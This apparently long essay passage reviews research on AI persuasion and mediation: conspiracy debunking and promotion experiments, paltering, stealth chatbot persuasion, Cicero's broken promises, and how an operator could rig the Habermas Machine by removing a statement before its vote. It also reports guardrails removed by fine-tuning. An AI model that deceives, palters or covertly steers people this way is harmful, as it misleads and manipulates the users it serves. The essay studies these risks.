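Helping professions have rules that advertisers and propagandists do not. A counsellor who betrays a client's confidence can lose their licence. University researchers usually need a review board's approval before they study people in crisis. Health data have more legal protection than most data. A developer in such a field may therefore face more scrutiny than one who makes a general chatbot, which would reverse the argument about neglect.

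The BetterHelp case supports this reply. The company's promise of privacy was enforceable, and under the final order each new violation can cost it up to $50,120. But the $7.8 million settlement for the original conduct was modest. At BetterHelp's minimum price of $60 a week, 10,000 new clients would bring in that much in 13 weeks, and the sharing attracted tens of thousands. Although this is revenue rather than profit, it suggests that the settlement alone would not deter a company that expected to get away with sharing for a few years. The order also came six years after the 2017 upload.

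Professional duties can also fail to cover the organisation that holds the data. Crisis Text Line required outside researchers to get approval from a review board, but according to Eysenbach, it apparently did not consult its own data ethics committee about Loris. Eysenbach adds that many companies have no review board, and that organisations can usually reuse data without consent once they have removed the identifying details. A review board has overseen Crisis Text Line's in-house research since 2023, after the damage to its reputation. Character.AI's therapist characters have no professional licence that a regulator could revoke.

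Much depends on how a company words its promises about customer data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that the company had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a sale of the business might include their data. The company also said in these statements that the same privacy terms would bind the buyer. A mediation service could go further and promise to delete each side's interviews once the dispute is over, so that no later buyer or thief could misuse them.

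Privacy rules do less about what a system has already learned. The terms the FTC announced require BetterHelp to tell the recipients to delete the data, but don't mention models trained on it. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line similarly asks Loris to delete the data it received, but not the software it built with that data. A law on health records also doesn't affect whether a warm model agrees with a frightened villager. Clinical standards could affect this if they required developers to test for it before release. The robotic health attendant study recommends making safety tests mandatory for medical models.

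A helping field can therefore be safer than an unregulated one if someone enforces its duties against both the company that runs the system and the professionals who use it. If a company uses a profession's reputation without taking on its duties, people face the extra exposure with little of the protection.

### Where the four views part

The four views differ on whether skills carry over from one field to another, whether a system's origin matters, and whether rules can be enforced. People who think a good purpose gives little protection believe that skills carry over almost completely, so it hardly matters who developed them or why. Those who expect the application area to reduce risk think origin matters because mediation requires designs that are of little use to a propagandist, such as agreements that need everyone's consent. Those who think a helping role adds risk also believe that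 origin matters, but they expect a system to carry a tendency to agree, stored secrets and perhaps its users' trust into other uses. Those who rely on enforcement can accept any of these claims, because their concern is whether someone can detect and penalize a breach.

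## Does persuasion built to inform also mislead?

Experiments can show whether persuasive skill carries over from good uses to bad ones. Thomas Costello of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues first drew wide attention with a system that talks people out of false beliefs. They then reversed its instructions and measured what people believed afterwards.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

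In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. One group then discussed the theory with the model, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that it was false. A control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

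In the first experiment, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and the difference had not faded two months later. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Overall, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs satisfy emotional needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic, whereas a model can respond to the specific evidence each person cites. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

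In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

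The method also works on other beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used it to weaken belief in claims of election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed them. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) had similar results with conspiracy theories about health. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

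### The same conversation in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, so it could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. The two sets of instructions differed only in which side to take, and in three of the four experiments they allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

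The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale. The last column shows how many of the model's supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, guardrails removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
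| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

For the first experiment, the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned GPT-4o to refuse almost nothing. This version misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, and given the margin of error, correcting people was more effective by about one point at most. The ordinary GPT-4o, which still had its guardrails, tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

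The fourth experiment used four newer models with their ordinary guardrails. Claude, Gemini and Grok moved beliefs in both directions, and further than GPT-4o had. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and usually argued against it instead. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was instructed to mislead.

These results are strong evidence that a good purpose gives little protection by itself. Rewriting the instructions, without any retraining, was enough to make a system that corrected false beliefs spread them instead. However, all the participants started out undecided, and people who firmly reject a theory may be harder to persuade.

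### Where the truth kept an advantage

The averages don't show that people changed their minds in different ways. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while the correcting model led a smaller number to largely abandon one. The newer models produced the same pattern.

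People were also much less willing to repeat what the misleading models told them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to publish it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish a critical one rose by 22 points. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, but neither increase was statistically clear. That share did not clearly change with Gemini, and it fell sharply with GPT-5.2.

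Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. In the river dispute, this caution would slow a rumour that depends on villagers repeating it, but it would not stop an operator who posts the rumour from a dozen false accounts.

Correction worked well too. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the second model had a full transcript of the first conversation. An influence operation's targets get a correction only if someone notices the operation and reaches them. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, the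 experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

A developer who monitored only user satisfaction could easily fail to notice that a model was being used to mislead people. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the correcting model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. But people do not consistently prefer the misleading model. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model argued as instructed, ratings favoured the correcting side by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

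People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, whichever side the model took. This fits the worry that an operator could exploit people's trust in a helpful AI, but the finding is only a correlation because the researchers measured trust and did not vary it.

### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only "accurate and truthful arguments". This made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories but hardly changed its ability to argue against them.

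Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, the model often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary version's, or 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost, and the conversations in which it did not comply account for the other 3. This split is approximate because the theories the model agreed to defend may have been the more defensible ones.

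An honest model should not have been able to raise belief in mostly false theories at all, yet this one still raised it by 4.6 points. It did so largely by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose an assistant tells the upstream villagers:

- The downstream village bought a large pump in March.
- Its council has met twice behind closed doors since then.
- The law sets no limit on pumping during a drought.

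All three statements could be true, and a fact-checker checking the message line by line would find nothing wrong with it. But a villager could reasonably conclude that the neighbours plan to drain the river, because the assistant has left out that the pump is for the school's well and that the council was discussing salaries.

Even when the model was free to lie, it often paltered, meaning it misled people with true statements. In the first three experiments, most of the claims it made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An accuracy rule therefore has to cover the conclusion a person is likely to draw, as well as each statement. Checking that conclusion is much harder, because the checker has to know what the message left out.

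Informing is even harder to distinguish from misleading in mediation, because a mediator's job includes leaving things out. A mediator may tell the upstream village that its neighbours are willing to share their measurements, but not what they said about the upstream mayor. A propaganda operator also selects from the truth, but only the mediator's selection serves both sides. A rule that banned selection would prevent mediation as well as propaganda.

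### What makes these conversations persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion helps to explain why the same system can work in both directions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the models, their training and their instructions, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. With a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. The gains from different changes were as follows:

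| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with an older version | 3.5 |
| A reward model that chose the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained the reward model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator without a large budget could use the same method.

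Conversations with more information were more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At that rate, the extra 15 claims would add about 4.5 points. Claims also seem to matter in debunking. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight variants of their debunking conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. The ADL, an anti-hate organisation, attributes that effect mainly to the facts the model supplies.

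Two techniques that resemble a mediator's were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens at length and draws out a person's own experiences. The other was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. This makes it less likely that an assistant trained to listen would be unusually good at propaganda, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, persuaders need to infer their listeners' beliefs.

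Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. This weakens one argument about the records that helping services accumulate, because an operator who stole a therapy company's records might not become much more persuasive in any single conversation. But the models had only demographic details, political leanings and people's stated reasons for their opinions, which reveal less than the fears someone confides to a counsellor. An operator could also use stolen records to choose whom to approach, which the experiment did not test.

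The persuasive gains had a cost in accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made the open-weight models slightly less accurate. The lies themselves do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, its false claims increased, but it became no more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments point the same way, since Gemini told far more falsehoods than Claude when it argued for a theory and raised belief less. (Gemini also declined to argue for the theory more often, so this comparison is weaker.)

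People who want to persuade honestly lose little persuasiveness by telling the truth. But a health charity might train its chatbot to change as many minds as possible about vaccines, and check only whether minds change. That training may favour making many claims over making careful ones, and the charity could end up misleading people without intending to. A benevolent purpose does not prevent this unless the charity also rewards accuracy.

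### Against expert persuaders

AI now persuades people better than human experts do in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

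The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of the information was false (a correlation of 0.05). The accuracy of such a conversation therefore depends on whoever builds and instructs the system.

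The experiment also included a benevolent application, charity fundraising. Participants talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's main instruction was to explain what individual donations achieve. A fraudster could give an AI the same instruction for a fake charity and invent the achievements.

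These effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. An operator who wanted lasting change would probably have to keep talking to people.

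### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In most of these experiments, participants were paid to discuss a chosen topic with a model set up to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the normal version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

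Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject raised, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments were also weak when they did appear. Adjusting for the people who never saw them raises the estimated effect to only 0.09 points. When basic income came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

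This result is reassuring about general chatbots, but less so about specialised ones. People open a mediation assistant to talk about their dispute, so an operator who took control of one would have a chance to persuade the user in almost every conversation, and could argue at length without seeming out of place. The main obstacle Velez and colleagues found would therefore largely disappear. Their participants also knew they were in a study and talking to an AI, unlike the targets of false personas.

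Hidden persuasion may be detectable, however, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. This would suit mediation well, because auditors could use invented disputes instead of reading private talks. They would still miss an instruction that took effect only when two particular villages were involved.

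### Which safeguards favour the truth?

Almost every part of a system built to inform people could also be used to mislead them. A reward model that predicts changes of opinion does so whether or not the new opinion is correct, and records of successful conversations could help train a persuader for either purpose. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study of expert persuaders, does not release most of its transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and withheld the rest. This is a rare case of researchers restricting access to a persuasive capability rather than only asking others to be careful with it.

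Some safeguards weaken honest and dishonest persuasion alike. Limiting the length and speed of replies would make propaganda less persuasive, but it would also make chatbots less effective at correcting it. Warning the public about AI persuasion might also make accurate information harder to spread, because distrust can make an honest chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT explain the consensus among economists to people with misconceptions, and told it not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

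With an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was more than twice as good at correcting false beliefs as at creating them. The instruction would be a sensible safeguard for a company that runs a mediation app and writes the instructions itself, since it takes almost no effort to add and would prevent many accidental falsehoods. But any operator who writes their own instructions can leave it out.

GPT-5.2 resisted misuse even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. This suggests that a developer can build a preference for accuracy into the model, where it is harder to remove. But that preference is not a reliable barrier. The experiment used one fixed set of instructions, while a determined operator would try many, so the operator's chance of success is probably higher than the 21% measured. FAR.AI had already removed GPT-4o's guardrails by fine-tuning it, even though OpenAI keeps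 that model's weights private. An operator who cannot get past GPT-5.2 can also use one of the models that complied.

The instructions matter so much because ordinary chatbots inform people fairly well by default. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had people in Britain research political topics with a chatbot or by searching the internet, and both groups learned about equally. A therapy or mediation assistant built on such a model starts out informing people fairly well, but so does an operator's assistant until the operator changes its instructions.

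Even a model that never states a falsehood offers limited protection in disputes that have no factual answer. The British participants changed their minds about policies, and no fact-checker could say which side was right. Much of mediation concerns questions of this kind, such as how much water is fair or whether an old insult still matters. An accuracy rule would stop an assistant from inventing a pump that the downstream village never bought, but the assistant could still remind the upstream village of every real reason it has to distrust its neighbours.

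## Do persuaders and mediators need to infer beliefs?

The argument that social abilities transfer easily from mediation to manipulation assumes that both require working out what people believe and want. If propagandists can persuade people without doing this, research that makes AI better at inferring beliefs and desires may help mediators more. Most persuasion experiments can't show whether persuaders need this ability, because a model may succeed by offering facts that would sway almost anyone. A better test is a game that a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the other player knows and wants.

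### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, play such a game. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target knows only five and starts out preferring a second proposal, but would choose the third if it knew all nine. The persuader therefore has to reveal two of the four effects the target doesn't know and withhold the other two.

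Here is an invented game that follows these rules. The persuader wants a villager to choose a canal. The villager wants better harvests, more fish and more jobs. She scores each plan by adding a point for each improvement and subtracting one for each loss. Brackets mark the four effects the villager does not know about.

| Plan | Harvests | Fish | Jobs | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
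|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | (+1) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wells | (+1) | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dam | +1 | (−1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The villager initially prefers the dam. If the persuader reveals that the canal would improve harvests and that the dam would kill fish, the villager switches to the canal. With only one of these facts, the two plans tie and the villager stays with the dam. If the persuader also reveals what the wells would do for harvests and jobs, the villager chooses the wells. To win, the persuader must steer the villager away from the best plan, but can do so without saying anything false.

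The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask or guess in the "hidden" condition. A persuader who does not know that the villager cares about fish has no reason to mention them.

Guessing seldom works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

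*(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]*

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then including both needed ones. The result is highest at six facts, where it is about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%.

### What o3 did when it had to ask

Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target with preferences the researchers assigned. In the third, people used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

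The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, revealed | Human persuaders, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did much better than people when the target's mental states were revealed to it, but no better than chance when they were hidden. The human results against the program come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, OpenAI's o1-preview also did well in the revealed games, winning 78% of them, but did not clearly beat chance in the hidden ones.

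The transcripts suggest that o3 failed partly because it argued before finding out what the target wanted. In one hidden game about AI policy, it argued three times that a proposal would speed up development and raise public trust before it asked about the target's preferences. It then learned that the target disliked both effects. On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions about the target's knowledge or preferences and revealed 5.3 facts per hidden game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts.

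Moore and colleagues think o3 matches familiar situations to familiar arguments, whereas people can model how someone's beliefs and desires produce a choice. They acknowledge other explanations, such as poor planning over several steps or trouble with a partner who volunteers nothing. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, describes studies that found representations of other people's beliefs inside language models and showed that altering them changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs. So o3 may have had some ability to represent the target's beliefs but failed to gather the information it needed.

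### Why people were easier to persuade

When the targets were people, o3 won about half of the hidden games while asking fewer than one question per game. It won more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically clear only in the revealed condition. Its leads of 17 and 6 points in the hidden condition could be due to chance.

The samples were small, especially in the third experiment. The researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice did not match the preferences they had calculated. This removed 65 of o3's 83 games in the revealed condition of that experiment, so the 94% is 17 wins in 18 games.

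Moore and colleagues also calculated how the program would have responded to the facts persuaders gave to people. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, whereas it persuaded the real targets 51% of the time. One reason is that people often say what they want without being asked. Another is that when two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might accept the one the persuader wanted. In the third experiment, o3 could also try to change what people valued, and it argued, for example, that tight safety controls often hide problems.

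Given what they knew, the people with assigned preferences almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Some of o3's success therefore came from finding proposals that suited both players, rather than from players' gullibility.

These results weaken the assumption that manipulation depends on inferring the target's beliefs. An operator can apparently persuade ordinary people by making many arguments and asking few questions, which fits the earlier finding that AI persuades largely through the number of facts it presents. Inferring beliefs may still matter with a guarded target, such as a diplomat. Moore and colleagues expect tailored arguments to work better on people who think carefully about what they hear, but they have not tested this.

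### Newer models

o3 is well behind today's leading models, so its failure in the hidden games may already be out of date. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models, some newer than o3 and some older, on a different task, in which a model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. To make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, the model can let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it.

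GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. This shows that a later model can plan actions around what others believe. But the model controls every character's movements, so it can work out what each one has seen without asking. In this respect, the task is closer to Moore and colleagues' revealed condition than to their hidden one.

All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment. But it may be weak evidence of honesty, because creating a false belief is harder. The model also has to prevent the character from seeing the truth.

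Developers can also add belief inference as a separate step. Ma and colleagues did so in their persuasive agent because they considered current models unreliable at inferring beliefs. They attributed this partly to a lack of background knowledge about mental states, so their agent combines step-by-step inference with added knowledge.

### How the Habermas Machine mediates

The best-known AI mediator predicts people's preferences as part of its basic design. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in several steps:

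1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
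6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the chance to earn a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine beats professionals. The discussions also increased agreement within groups, widening the gap between the shares on each side of an issue by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

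The system took minority views into account. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the system gave this view a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% in its revised ones.

Predicting preferences seems to have been essential. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. The small model trained on people's rankings also performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted. A mediator of this kind therefore relies more on inferring beliefs than o3 did when it persuaded people.

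But the machine starts with an easier problem than o3 faced in the hidden games, because each participant writes down an opinion, usually with reasons, so the machine never has to decide what to ask.

### Mediators can also ask

Several other AI mediators have not had to infer much. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a buyer and a seller quarrelled over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Each side divided 100 points among its aims, and both the AI mediator and the novice human mediators could see the allocations. The buyer, also an AI, gave 14 points to keeping its review online, and sellers gave an average of 30 to having it removed. A mediator who knows this can suggest that the buyer remove the review in return for something else. The AI mediator suggested more trades than the human mediators and was better at reducing negative emotion,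 but there was only weak evidence that it helped the two sides gain more overall.

Better inference does not guarantee better mediation either. Bergen and Kraus found that their assistant estimated students' preferences much more accurately than professional mediators did. Yet on a five-point scale, students' trust in the mediator rose by 0.67 points with the AI and 0.64 with the professionals. Their confidence in an outcome that would suit everyone rose by 0.80 points with the AI and 0.73 with the professionals. These are short-term ratings from a small sample, so the study could have missed a real advantage.

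A facilitator may not need to know the facts under discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 138 groups of three who had to choose the best job candidate when each member had different information. With an AI facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, although the facilitator saw neither the candidates' ratings nor the correct answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a similar experiment with 281 groups of five, found that AI facilitation led people to share more information, and a wider range of it.

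This task is almost the reverse of Moore and colleagues' game, where the persuader wins by withholding some facts. These groups do best when everyone shares what they know. In the canal example, a facilitator who brought out all four missing facts would lead the villager to choose the wells. An assistant can encourage this sharing without inferring what anyone secretly believes, and the skill is of little use to someone who wants to hide the facts that favor the wells.

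### Later tests and criticisms

Later work has been less favourable to AI mediation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities. Ordinary language models joined their five-minute live chats and there was no simulated election, so the study was not a direct replication of the Habermas Machine. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants still preferred having them.

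The facilitators also changed where the money went, moving some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, although their instructions were about reaching agreement or running a good discussion. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this steering occurred. Many also said that the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although participation had not become more equal. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the charities' shares in advance, so another experiment should check the result. If it holds up, an AI mediator can steer a group without anyone intending it, and asking participants whether they are satisfied will not detect the problem.

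Philosophers and political theorists have questioned the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so building a machine to maximise endorsement misapplies his theory. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule already favours a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such technical solutions can take the politics out of political disputes.

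In reply to part of this, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without fully sharing its view. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but people's opinions changed too, and a system can be part of a process that changes minds without being trained to persuade. Tessler said the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). In an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these changes in opinion.

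### Which part would have to change?

To make the Habermas Machine steer a group, an operator could leave the preference model alone and change which statements reach the vote. Suppose the system has drafted three statements for five villagers:

- a one-season trial with shared control of the sluices;
- a one-season trial in which the upstream council controls the sluices;
- permanent control by the upstream council.

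The model predicts that three villagers would rank them in this order and that the other two would put the second statement first and the shared trial second. The shared trial beats the second statement by three votes to two and permanent control by five to none, so an honest system returns the shared trial.

Now suppose the operator deletes the shared trial before the simulated vote. The second statement beats permanent control by five to none. The villagers receive a proposal that they all prefer to the alternative, without knowing that most of them would have preferred something else. This manipulation uses all of the mediator's belief inference. Every prediction was correct, and the more accurate the model is, the more precisely the operator can find the most one-sided statement that the group will still accept.

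An operator could also change the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that a different rule could give minorities more weight, but the operator could use the same control to give allies extra weight. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a new prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement. That has honest uses, such as setting an agenda, but it would also show a propagandist which disagreements to exploit.

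Simpler tools are even easier to change. The neutrality of the discussion assistant in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) comes from written instructions not to argue for or against a policy or use emotional pressure. Someone who controls the assistant can delete those instructions.

Participants have some protection, because they can reject a statement or ask for shared control in their critiques. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people the model's predictions about them, so they can correct mistakes. This would not reveal the deleted statement, since the predictions in the example contain no mistakes. The villagers would need to see every candidate statement and the voting rule, or be able to add their own statement.

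### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined both kinds of skill. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. Cicero predicted what the other players intended to do, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to match its plan. It needed these predictions to cooperate, and it also used them to compete, because only one player can win outright.

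Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest. Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to support England. Cicero revised its plans every turn, so it may have sincerely made some promises that it later broke, but this does not explain a promise that contradicted a plan it already had.

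Nguyen cites a 2024 assessment of Cicero's play as evidence that language models can consistently beat people at Diplomacy while still having difficulty with deception and persuasion. Cicero could therefore predict other players well without being very persuasive, while o3 persuaded people without finding out much about them.

### What carries over

Mediation and manipulation rely on some social abilities to different degrees. The ability to produce convincing arguments is easily used for either. Predicting what a group will accept is useful for manipulation when an operator controls the tool the group uses, but a propagandist who posts messages to strangers may hardly need it. Getting people to share everything they know helps a mediator and often works against a manipulator.

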